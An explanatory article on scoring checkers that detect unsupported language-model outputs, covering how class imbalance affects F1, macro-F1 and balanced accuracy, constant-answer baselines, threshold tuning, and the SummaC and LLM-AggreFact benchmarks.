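# Balanced accuracy and F1 under class imbalance when detecting unsupported model outputs

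## What a checker does and how its verdicts are counted

Language models often write statements that their source material does not support, which researchers usually call hallucinations. A model that summarizes a news article may add a detail the article lacks, and a model that answers a question from retrieved documents may get a number wrong. A checker is a program that labels a piece of model output as supported or unsupported. Some checkers are small models built for the job, while others are general-purpose language models with a suitable prompt. Researchers evaluate a checker by running it on a test set that people have already labelled and reducing the results to a score, often balanced accuracy or F1. Class imbalance, where one label is much more common in the test set than the other, affects the two scores differently, so the same checker can look good by one score and poor by the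 other.

### Claim and source in, label out

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of nearly 18,000 model responses with human labels, contains a typical case. The question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. One retrieved passage gave 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for a 3D ultrasound, and 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. The model's answer recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which annotators marked as a conflict with the source. Both numbers appear in the passage, so a checker that only matched phrases would miss the error.

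*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers, defines the task as a function M(D, c) that takes a document D and a claim c and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. If there are several documents, the claim is supported when at least one of them supports it. Many checkers first compute a score, then use a threshold to turn it into a label. The MiniCheck models return "supported" when the score is above 0.5. Vectara, which publishes a leaderboard of hallucination rates, treats a summary as hallucinated if its own checker scores it below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

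Test sets differ on whether they measure support or truth. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues label a statement as hallucinated if the source does not contain it, even when it may well be true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, counts a claim as a hallucination only if nothing in the record of the agent's work backs it and outside evidence refutes it. By that definition, only 0.9% of the responses from the model GPT-6 Astra contained a hallucination. But 14.78% of its claims had no backing in the agent's record and were confirmed by outside evidence. Those claims would all be unsupported under the RAGTruth rule.

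The human labels are also imperfect. In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and on 78.8% of the marked passages. Every metric below treats the human label as correct.

### Why unsupported items are rare in one test set and common in another

Prevalence (π) is the share of items in a test set that are unsupported. It depends partly on which model wrote the text. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a prevalence of 4.4% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for Llama-2-7B among the RAGTruth answers to questions. Those models are old, but small models can still be wrong more often than right. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) found that 66.4% to 87.6% of generations were wrong, depending on the model, even on prompts the models could sometimes answer correctly.

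The share of outputs with unsupported content also varies by task. Niu and colleagues gave the same six models three tasks, and annotators found unsupported content in 68.6% of the business descriptions written from structured data, 29.1% of the answers to questions, and 27.6% of the summaries of recent news.

Prevalence also depends on how the test set is built. Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer and harder, and the leading models' hallucination rates rose well above their old values. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a larger share of unsupported claims on TruthfulQA, a set of deliberately misleading questions, than on TriviaQA, which has ordinary trivia questions. The treatment of unverifiable claims matters too. Of the paper's 85,022 claims, 5,540 were hallucinated and another 2,189 were unverifiable for lack of evidence.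 If an evaluation with only two labels drops the unverifiable claims, prevalence is 6.7%, and if it counts them as unsupported, prevalence is 9.1%.

The unit of counting can matter more than any of this. A common rule, which *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also follows, makes a whole response unsupported if annotators marked even one passage in it. Long responses then have many chances to fail. If each of 30 claims in a response had an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, of responses would contain at least one. (Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure.) The published numbers show gaps of this size:

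- Across the 18 agent set-ups in *AgenticFinBench*, hallucinations make up between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of responses contain one.
- Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, counted words. In the test portion of RAGTruth's business descriptions, 4.0% of words are unsupported, whereas 68.6% of the responses in the full corpus contain something unsupported.

Changing the unit of counting can reverse the ranking of models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models name software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per generation (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts and a refusal contains no invented packages.

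A test set with 5% unsupported items and one with 90% may both be reasonable, and may even come from similar text. Prevalence depends on the unit being judged and on the definition of "unsupported", so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret without both.

### The four counts

Once a checker has labelled every item, each item falls into one of four groups. "Positive" here means unsupported, because the checker's purpose is to find unsupported items. A true positive (TP) is an unsupported item that the checker flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsupported item that it passes. A false positive (FP) is a supported item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a supported item that it passes. The confusion matrix is a table of the number of items in each group.

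Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. With claims as the cases, it looks like this:

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) | 100 |
| Supported claims | 90 (FP) | 810 (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 10%. The flag rate, the share of all claims that the checker flags, is 17%. The hallucination rates on leaderboards such as Vectara's are flag rates, so a leaderboard that relied on the checker in this example would report 17% when the true rate is 10%.

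All the basic metrics are calculated from the four counts. The third column below gives their values for this example, and the last column gives their values for the same verdicts when "positive" means supported instead.

| Metric | Formula | Positive = unsupported | Positive = supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 890/1,000 = 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80/170 = 47.1% | 810/830 = 97.6% |
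| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 80.0% | 810/900 = 90.0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 810/900 = 90.0% | 80/100 = 80.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160/270 = 0.593 | 1,620/1,730 = 0.936 |
| Macro-F1 | (F1 of unsupported + F1 of supported) / 2 | 0.765 | 0.765 |

Recall, or the true positive rate t, is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags. The share it passes as supported, 20% here, is the false-verification rate. Specificity is the share of supported claims that the checker passes, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate f, which is 10% here. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it measures how far a user can trust a flag. In this example, fewer than half of the flags are correct, even though the checker handles both kinds of claim fairly well, because it wrongly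 flags 90 of the 900 supported claims and correctly flags only 80 of the 100 unsupported ones.

Balanced accuracy gives each class half the weight, whatever its size. With 100 unsupported and 900 supported claims, one unsupported claim counts as much as nine supported ones. A value of 50% means that the checker flags unsupported and supported claims at the same rate. Some papers report Youden's J, also called informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate, t − f. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so it carries the same information on another scale. Here J is 0.70.

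F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the table. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs than an ordinary average. For 47.1% and 80.0%, the ordinary average is 63.5% and F1 is 59.3%. True negatives do not appear in the formula. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, which give an F1 of 0.900 for any number of true negatives. The score is therefore the same for a checker that wrongly flags every supported item (no true negatives) and one that wrongly flags about one in a thousand (10,000 true negatives).

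Macro-F1 also counts the true negatives, because they are the true positives of the supported class. Another formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the two classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. It would give 0.782 here instead of 0.765, so a paper that reports macro-F1 should state its formula.

### Which class is positive

The last column of the table describes the same checker, claims and verdicts, but swaps which class is called positive. Recall and specificity trade places, so their average, balanced accuracy, doesn't change. Macro-F1 doesn't change either, because it averages F1 over both classes. F1 rises from 0.593 to 0.936, which makes the same checker look excellent instead of mediocre.

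Published work uses both conventions. *MiniCheck* codes supported as 1, so its true positives are claims that the checker rightly passed. This choice doesn't affect the paper's metric, which is balanced accuracy. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025), a paper about building knowledge graphs automatically, also treats errors as the negative class in a test of factual-error detection, but it computes precision as TN / (TN + FN) and recall as TN / (TN + FP). The resulting F1 is therefore that of the error class. A reader who assumed the usual formula would take it for the F1 of the correct statements, which could be very different. From here on, "positive" means unsupported, and F1 means the F1 of the unsupported class unless stated otherwise.

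### Thresholds and curves

Each number so far applies to a single threshold. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, with 2,000 test cases and a prevalence of 10%, lowering the threshold for flagging a case from 0.5 to 0.28 raised recall from 82% to 95% and cut precision from 60.3% to 35.3%, although the cases' scores did not change.

Two kinds of curve show a checker's performance at every threshold. One is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting half.

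A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. Average precision, a common summary of the curve, is the mean of the precision values weighted by the gain in recall at each threshold.

### Why plain accuracy fails

Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to understand but the least useful under imbalance. It equals π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity, where π is the prevalence of unsupported claims. At a prevalence of 10%, specificity gets 90% of the weight, so how well the checker finds unsupported claims has little effect on accuracy.

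In the example, the checker catches 80 of the 100 unsupported claims and is 89.0% accurate. A program that passed every claim without reading it would catch none and be 90.0% accurate. This is the accuracy paradox, and it gets worse as unsupported items become rarer. Baygin and colleagues compare the same two strategies on 10,000 cases with a prevalence of 1%. The model that finds 80 of the 100 positives is 94.9% accurate, and the rule that never flags anything is 99.0% accurate.

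## How each metric moves with the share of unsupported items, and what a constant answer scores

A checker that never flags anything has high accuracy when unsupported items are rare, and one that flags everything can get a high F1 when they are common. We can use algebra to work out how large the effect on F1 is and when it changes how we judge a real checker.

### The formulas

A checker's score on any of these metrics depends on three numbers: its recall t, its false positive rate f, and the prevalence π. As shares of all items, the four counts are:

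- true positives: πt
- false negatives: π(1 − t)
- false positives: (1 − π)f
- true negatives: (1 − π)(1 − f)

Putting these into the definitions of the metrics gives:

- precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)
- F1 = 2πt / (π(1 + t) + (1 − π)f)
- balanced accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2

The flag rate q is πt + (1 − π)f, so F1 also equals 2πt / (π + q).

Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and the area under the ROC curve depend only on t and f, not on π. Precision does depend on π, because a test set with more supported items gives the checker more chances to raise a false flag. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) tested the precision formula on artificial data. It measured a classifier's precision-recall curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used the formula to predict the curve for a test set with one positive for every ten negatives. The prediction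 closely matched the curve measured on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

The formulas show what happens when π changes and t and f stay the same. That is realistic if one test set has more unsupported items of the same kind. But prevalence often differs because another model wrote the text or the task was different, and then the errors may also be easier or harder to spot. Balanced accuracy would then change too, because it corrects for prevalence but not for difficulty.

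### One checker at five prevalences

Take a checker that flags 80% of unsupported items and 20% of supported ones:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4% | 28.6% | 58.5% | 80% |
| 25% | 57.1% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 80% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 86.5% | 74.0% | 80% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 88.4% | 58.5% | 80% |

F1 triples between the first row and the last, although t and f stay the same. Most of the rise happens when π is low. As π approaches 100%, precision approaches 100% and F1 levels off at 2t/(1 + t), which is 88.9% here. As π approaches zero, F1 also approaches zero for any checker that raises some false flags. Baygin and colleagues give an extreme case with t = 80% and f = 10%, where F1 falls from 84.2% at π = 50% to 1.6% at π = 0.1%.

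Macro-F1 is highest in the middle of the table and falls towards both ends because the rarer class's F1 lowers it. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper about evaluating language models as judges, objects to macro-F1 for this reason and because a few errors on the common class can change it drastically. Suppose a test set has 10 unsupported and 990 supported items, and a checker finds 8 of the 10 unsupported items. If it also wrongly flags 2 supported items, its macro-F1 and balanced accuracy are both 89.9%. If it wrongly flags 12, macro-F1 drops to 76.3%, but balanced accuracy drops only to 89.4%.

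Macro-F1 is not obviously the worse metric in this example. The ten extra false flags cut precision from 80% to 40%, which anyone reviewing the flags would notice. Balanced accuracy hardly changes because ten errors are a small share of 990 supported items. Measuring errors as a share of each class keeps balanced accuracy stable across prevalences, but it can also hide a problem that matters to users when unsupported items are rare.

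Prevalence can also change which of two checkers has the higher F1. Suppose checker A has t = 60% and f = 2%, and checker B, which flags more items, has t = 90% and f = 20%. At a prevalence of 5%, A has the higher F1, 60.6% against 31.6%, but at 80% B does, 92.3% against 74.8%. Their F1 scores are equal at a prevalence of about 25%. B has the higher balanced accuracy at every prevalence, 85% against 79%.

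*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a geometric explanation. Each checker is a point, with f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis. For a given prevalence, all checkers with the same F1 lie on a straight line, and these lines all meet at the point (−π/(1 − π), 0). When π is small, that point is close to the origin and F1 ranks checkers almost as precision does. When π is near 100%, the point is far to the left, the lines are almost horizontal, and F1 ranks checkers almost as recall does. F1 can therefore favor the checker whose flags are most often correct on a test set with few unsupported items, but the checker that misses the fewest unsupported items on a test set where nearly all items are unsupported.

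One remedy is to calculate F1 at a fixed prevalence. At 50%, the formula becomes 2t/(1 + t + f), which Piérard and colleagues call the skew-insensitive version of F1. Anyone who knows t and f can compute it, whatever the prevalence of the original test set.

### What a checker scores without reading anything

A metric's value is hard to judge without knowing what a useless checker would score. The simplest useless checkers are constant predictors, which always flag or never flag. A slightly more general kind flags a random share q of the items. Since it ignores the items' content, it flags unsupported and supported items at the same rate, so t = f = q. Its scores follow from the formulas:

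- Its balanced accuracy is (q + 1 − q)/2 = 50%, whatever q and π are.
- Its precision is π, because a random sample of items contains unsupported ones in proportion to their share.
- Its F1 is 2πq/(π + q), which rises with q.

A checker that always flags has q = 1 and an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). It never passes anything, so its F1 on the supported class is zero and its macro-F1, the mean of the two, is π/(1 + π). A checker that never flags has an F1 of zero and a macro-F1 of (1 − π)/(2 − π).

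| Prevalence | Always flag: F1 | Always flag: macro-F1 | Never flag: F1 | Never flag: macro-F1 | Flag half at random: F1 | Balanced accuracy of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 48.7% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 44.4% | 0% | 16.7% | 61.5% | 50% |
| 95% | 97.4% | 48.7% | 0% | 4.8% | 65.5% | 50% |

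An F1 of 88% could therefore be an excellent result or worse than having no checker. Macro-F1 is harder to inflate. A checker that ignores its input gets its highest expected macro-F1, 50% on a large test set, by flagging items at random at the rate π.

Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, derived such expected scores for many metrics. They proposed that any new model should score at least as high as the best expected score from random or constant flagging. For F1, always flagging gives that best score. *The optimal input-independent baseline for binary classification* (2023) proves that no other method that ignores the input has a better expected score, as long as the items are in random order and the metric doesn't depend on their order. So 2π/(1 + π) is the highest expected F1 for a checker that doesn't read the items.

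Published F1 scores in another field follow this baseline closely. *Impact of Action Unit Occurrence Patterns on Detection* (Hinduja, Canavan and Aathreya, 2020) collects results from programs that detect facial movements in video frames. On one dataset, the correlation between how common a movement was and the F1 for detecting it averaged about 0.92 across the published methods. The detectors averaged an F1 of 75% on a movement present in 62% of frames, and 36% on a movement present in 18% of frames. By the formula above, always answering "present" would score about 77% and 31%, so the average published detector did slightly worse than a constant answer on the common movement.

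The arithmetic of F1 may not explain the whole correlation, because detectors also have fewer examples of rare movements to learn from. Hinduja and colleagues trained two networks and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.95 between a movement's frequency and its F1. For the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on prevalence, the correlations were still 0.58 and 0.64, so rare movements were probably also harder to detect.

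### When always flagging beats a real checker

At a prevalence of 80%, the checker with t = 80% and f = 20% has a lower F1 than always flagging (86.5% against 88.9%) but a higher balanced accuracy (80% against 50%).

The general condition takes three lines. Always flagging has the higher F1 when

2π/(1 + π) > 2πt / (π(1 + t) + (1 − π)f).

Dividing both sides by 2π and cross-multiplying gives

π + πt + (1 − π)f > t + πt.

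The πt terms cancel, which leaves

**t < π + (1 − π)f.**

The right-hand side is the share of all items that are either unsupported or wrongly flagged, which is everything except the true negatives. So always flagging beats the checker when the share of unsupported items that the checker misses is larger than the share of all items that it correctly passes. This happens at a prevalence of 80%, where the checker above misses 20% of unsupported items and correctly passes only 16% of all items.

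Solving for π gives a break-even prevalence of (t − f)/(1 − f), above which always flagging has a higher F1 than the checker. The break-even prevalence is 75% for this checker and 94.7% for a much better one with t = 95% and f = 5%. Even a checker that never raises a false flag has a lower F1 than always flagging if its recall is below π. For example, with t = 85%, f = 0 and a prevalence of 90%, the checker's balanced accuracy is 92.5%, but its F1 is 91.9%, compared with 94.7% for always flagging.

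Flach and Kull point out in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that any model whose precision or recall is below the prevalence π has a lower F1 than always flagging. A model can also have a lower F1 than always flagging when neither is below π, as the checker in the table does at a prevalence of 80%, with a precision of 94.1% and a recall of exactly 80%.

Real models can also have a lower F1 than always flagging, even at a fairly ordinary prevalence. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms to predict heart disease in a dataset where 45.9% of patients had it. Always predicting disease gives an F1 of 62.9% at that prevalence, and two of the five algorithms, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours, scored lower. The test set contained only about 30 patients, so this is weak evidence about the algorithms.

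A checker with a lower F1 than flagging everything can still be useful if its correct passes have value. Flach and Kull describe precision and recall as suited to tasks where true negatives add no value, such as web search, where nobody benefits from a list of correctly rejected pages. A checker's true negatives are supported claims that a user can accept without further work. If everything is flagged, the user has to verify everything by hand, just as they would without a checker. I expect most users would prefer the checker despite its lower F1.

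### Tuning the threshold for F1

Developers often choose a checker's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the highest F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows where that threshold lies. Its simplest result applies to calibrated scores, which match real frequencies, so 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are unsupported. With such scores, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the checker can attain.

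F1 is 2 × TP divided by the sum of the number of unsupported items and the number of flagged items. Suppose the checker has flagged its most suspicious items and F1 is currently F. If the next item has probability s of being unsupported, flagging it adds 2s to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if 2s > F, or s > F/2. The checker therefore maximizes F1 by flagging items until the next item's probability falls below half the current F1.

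Since F1 can't exceed 100%, the best threshold for calibrated scores is never above 0.5. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, the scores weren't calibrated, and the threshold with the highest F1 was 0.568. Only 8 of the roughly 49 test cases with scores between 0.5 and 0.568 were positive, or about 16%. The best F1 was 73.8%, so labeling a case positive lowered F1 if its real probability was below about 37%, whatever its score was.

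The half-F1 rule also means that the label that maximizes expected F1 for an item depends on the other items in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If it is the most suspicious item in its batch, flagging it maximizes expected F1. If every other item in a large batch has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 67%, so the threshold is about 0.33 and the same item should not be flagged.

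Balanced accuracy has a different best threshold from F1. Flagging an item that has probability s of being unsupported raises expected recall in proportion to s/π and the expected false positive rate in proportion to (1 − s)/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, so it improves expected balanced accuracy whenever s > π. At 5% prevalence and a best F1 of 60%, the threshold should be 0.05 for balanced accuracy and 0.30 for F1. At 80% prevalence, it should be 0.80 for balanced accuracy and at most 0.50 for F1. Tuning for F1 therefore tends to flag fewer items than tuning for balanced accuracy when unsupported items are rare, and more when they are common.

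Such disagreements are common in practice. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov et al., 2022) compared six thresholds for a rain forecast over 12 days. F1 and balanced accuracy disagreed in 55.6% of the comparisons between two thresholds.

Suppose the checker is uninformative and gives every item the same calibrated score, π. If it flags a share q of the items, half of its F1 is πq/(π + q), which is always less than π. Every further flag therefore raises expected F1, so tuning for F1 makes the checker flag everything. At a prevalence of 5%, the best attainable F1 is 9.5% and the threshold is 4.8%, which is below every item's score of 5%. Some published checkers come close to flagging everything.

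Lipton and colleagues saw this happen in a system that assigned biomedical articles subject terms from a list of 26,853. They tuned the thresholds to maximize the average F1 over all terms. For the term "Platypus", the model had almost no useful information, and its best F1 was below 0.05%. The tuned threshold was about 0.02%. The system assigned "Platypus" and several other rare terms to more than a third of the test documents, but the average F1 did not reveal this because it covered thousands of terms.

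Tuning on a small labelled sample with few unsupported items can cause the opposite problem. If an uninformative checker happens to give its highest score to an unsupported item, flagging only that item can give a higher F1 on the sample than flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues calculate that this can happen with samples smaller than about (1 − π)/π², which is 380 items at a prevalence of 5% and 9,900 at 1%. The developer would then have a checker that flags almost nothing, and its F1 would be lower on new data than on the sample.

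### Metrics with a fixed baseline

Gösgens and colleagues say that a metric has a constant baseline if a checker that flags a fixed number of items at random gets the same expected score whatever that number is and whatever the true labels are. They consider this perhaps the most important of a metric's less obvious properties. Balanced accuracy has a constant baseline of 50%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) have a constant baseline of zero. F1, accuracy and macro-F1 have no constant baseline. For example, at a prevalence of 50%, flagging half of the items at random gives a macro-F1 of 50% on a large test set, but flagging all of them gives 33.3%.

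The definition formally excludes checkers that give every item the same label. If all the true labels were also the same, such a checker could be entirely right or entirely wrong, so no single baseline would fit both cases. On a test set with both supported and unsupported items, balanced accuracy is still exactly 50% for either constant answer.

A metric can have a constant baseline and still vary with prevalence. In Baygin and colleagues' example with t = 80% and f = 10%, kappa falls from 0.700 to 0.014 as prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%. A kappa of zero always means no skill, but a low positive kappa may come from a good checker on a test set with few unsupported items. Balanced accuracy and J have constant baselines and, at fixed t and f, don't change with prevalence.

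*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024), a review, gives less weight to constant baselines, classing them among the structural properties of metrics, which can help with interpretation but don't come from the needs of a particular application. This is a fair objection to choosing a metric by its baseline alone. For example, a team that pays people to review flags needs to know precision, which has to depend on prevalence because the reviewers' workload does.

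Flach and Kull rescale F1 to get F-gain, which is (F1 − π) / ((1 − π) × F1). Always flagging has an F-gain of 0.5 at every prevalence π. For the checker with t = 80% and f = 20%, F-gain falls from 0.87 at a prevalence of 5% to 0.75 at 50% and 0.375 at 80%, while F1 rises from 28.6% at 5% to 86.5% at 80%.

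## SummaC and LLM-AggreFact: benchmarks whose parts range from mostly supported to mostly unsupported

Researchers often test checkers on benchmarks that combine several datasets, and the share of unsupported outputs can vary widely between those datasets. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues faced this problem when they built SummaC, a benchmark for checkers of news summaries (*SUMMAC*, 2021). LLM-AggreFact, a successor that developers still use in 2026, kept SummaC's metric but changed the rule for setting checkers' thresholds.

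### Six datasets, one yes/no task

SummaC combines the six largest datasets then available in which people had judged whether machine-written summaries were consistent with the original article. The judgments came in different forms, such as ratings from 1 to 5 or lists of error types, and Laban and colleagues converted them all to one of two labels, consistent or inconsistent. In SummaC, "positive" means consistent, so unsupported summaries are the negatives.

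| Dataset | When a summary counts as consistent | Share consistent | Always "consistent": F1 of the consistent class | Always "inconsistent": F1 of the inconsistent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | It was the consistent one in a ranking task | 49.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| XSumFaith | No hallucination of any kind | 10.2% | 18.5% | 94.6% |
| Polytope | None of five types of accuracy error | 6.6% | 12.4% | 96.6% |
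| FactCC | The dataset's authors judged it consistent | 85.0% | 91.9% | 26.1% |
| SummEval | All three annotators gave it 5 out of 5 | 90.6% | 95.1% | 17.2% |
| FRANK | Most of three annotators found no error | 33.2% | 49.8% | 80.1% |

The last two columns apply the formula for a constant answer's F1 to SummaC's shares. A program that always answers "consistent" would score 12.4% on Polytope and 95.1% on SummEval. If inconsistent summaries are the positive class instead, the same program scores zero on all six datasets because it never flags one. A program that always answers "inconsistent" would score 96.6% on Polytope and 17.2% on SummEval.

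CoGenSumm, Polytope, FactCC and SummEval all use articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, yet their shares of consistent summaries range from 6.6% to 90.6%, so the articles don't explain these differences. The labelling rules and the choice of summarization models probably matter more.

### Why SummaC uses balanced accuracy

The papers that introduced the six datasets evaluated checkers in different ways. Some measured how often a checker ranked a consistent summary above an inconsistent one of the same article, but several of the datasets lack such pairs. Others reported correlations with human ratings. Correlation needs no threshold, but Laban and colleagues considered it an unusual way to evaluate a classifier with yes/no labels. The FactCC paper used F1 and balanced accuracy.

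Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of consistent summaries varied so much between datasets. With this metric, always predicting the majority class scores 50% on every dataset, which makes scores easier to compare. They also found it simple to interpret. Their secondary metric was the area under the ROC curve.

The best checker in the paper, SummaC-Conv, had an average balanced accuracy of 74.4%. It uses a language model to estimate how strongly each sentence of the article supports each sentence of the summary, then combines those estimates into one score. The best earlier method, QuestEval, scored 69.4%. It generates questions and compares the answers from the article with those from the summary. A simple baseline that checks whether names in the summary appear in the article scored 56.8%. These results are from 2021 and don't indicate what checkers can do now.

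The choice of metric matters a lot on Polytope, where SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy was 62.7%, modest but better than chance. Always answering "inconsistent" has a balanced accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 96.6% for the inconsistent class. To match that F1 at its actual balanced accuracy, SummaC-Conv would have to flag almost every summary, including at least 98% of the inconsistent ones and about 73% of the consistent ones.

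Balanced accuracy also has a drawback on Polytope, where only about 42 of the 634 test summaries are consistent. Changing the verdict on one consistent summary moves balanced accuracy by about 1.2 points, compared with less than 0.1 points for an inconsistent one.

### A separate threshold for each dataset

Balanced accuracy requires yes/no answers, but most checkers in SummaC produce scores. Laban and colleagues therefore chose a threshold for each checker on each dataset, using its labelled validation data. For XSumFaith, Polytope and SummEval, they made the validation and test sets by separating even-numbered from odd-numbered items. The two halves have a similar class balance and come from the same summarization models.

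This measures how well a checker can do once someone has labelled several hundred similar examples. A user with a new kind of document usually has no such labels. If the new documents differed from the old ones only in prevalence, the old threshold would still be best for balanced accuracy, which depends only on t and f. But a checker's scores may also shift with the length or style of the text, in which case the old threshold may work badly.

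*MiniCheck* reports scores on LLM-AggreFact both with a threshold tuned for each dataset and with a fixed threshold at the midpoint of each checker's score range, usually 0.5. These are averages from 2024, when the benchmark had ten datasets:

| Checker | Tuned for each dataset | Fixed threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.1% | 74.7% | 0.4 |
| AlignScore | 72.2% | 70.4% | 1.8 |
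| SummaC-Conv | 71.3% | 62.1% | 9.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 70.4% | 67.9% | 2.5 |
| QAFactEval | 69.4% | 66.5% | 2.9 |
| DAE | 68.5% | 64.9% | 3.6 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 62.9% | 61.0% | 1.9 |

Among the six older checkers, SummaC-Conv ranks second with tuned thresholds and fifth with a fixed one. Its printed dataset scores average 70.6% with tuned thresholds and 61.0% with a fixed one, slightly less than the averages in the table, but the gap between the two settings is still more than nine points. SummaC-ZS, a simpler version without trained parameters, scored lower than SummaC-Conv in the 2021 paper but scores higher here with a fixed threshold.

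On FactCheck-GPT, one of the ten datasets, SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy was 74.3% with a tuned threshold and 53.4% with the fixed threshold of 0.5. Its scores clearly helped separate supported from unsupported claims, so at 0.5 it was probably giving nearly every claim the same label. These results don't show whether SummaC-Conv needs a different threshold for each dataset or whether a single threshold other than 0.5 would work well on all ten.

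Training data can make a fixed threshold work better. MiniCheck-FT5 without its synthetic training examples scored 69.1% with tuned thresholds and 59.9% with a fixed one. With those examples, the gap shrank from 9.2 points to 0.4.

LLM-AggreFact ranks checkers without tuning because its creators wanted systems that work on new tasks as they are. This better predicts performance on unfamiliar material, though it can understate how well a checker would perform for a team that has labels to tune with. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduced the public ranking, recommends that users explore tuning in practice but notes that frontier language models gain little from it.

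Tuning for balanced accuracy can also make a checker worse at estimating how often a model hallucinates. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tuned a checker's threshold on one model's outputs from RAGTruth, then used the checker to estimate the share of unsupported claims from five other models. They repeated this for each model and each of four kinds of text. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the average error of the estimates was 3.9 percentage points without tuning and 14.8 after tuning for balanced accuracy. Tuning also increased the error on the other three kinds of text. Choosing the threshold that gave the most accurate estimate on the outputs used for tuning reduced the error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries to 1.9 points.

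A likely reason is that extra false flags lower balanced accuracy only slightly when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 8% of claims are unsupported, and a lower threshold raises recall by 10 points and the false positive rate by 5. Balanced accuracy improves by 2.5 points, but the share of claims flagged rises by 5.4 points, of which 4.6 are false flags.

### LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets

LLM-AggreFact covers more than news summaries. *MiniCheck* introduced it with ten datasets, and its maintainers later added RAGTruth. The benchmark excludes datasets in which a model inserted errors on purpose, in order to focus on errors that models make naturally. Claims that annotators marked as only partially supported count as unsupported, which raises prevalence in datasets such as WiCE and REVEAL.

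*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the number of supported and unsupported claims in each test set and the share of each that its checker labelled correctly. The checker combines the answers of three commercial models, and Hobbs and Hinson are founders of the company that sells it. The F1 scores below are calculated from these figures, with unsupported as the positive class.

| Dataset | What the claims come from | Unsupported | Always flag: F1 | GauntletScore: F1 | GauntletScore: balanced accuracy |
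|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and business descriptions | 7.8% | 14.4% | 49.0% | 87.8% |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 10.2% | 18.5% | 57.4% | 76.5% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of council meetings | 19.4% | 32.5% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 19.7% | 33.0% | 37.2% | 60.0% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 23.7% | 38.3% | 62.5% | 74.7% |
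| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 27.5% | 43.1% | 67.0% | 77.5% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 41.3% | 58.5% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 48.9% | 65.7% | 76.7% | 75.0% |
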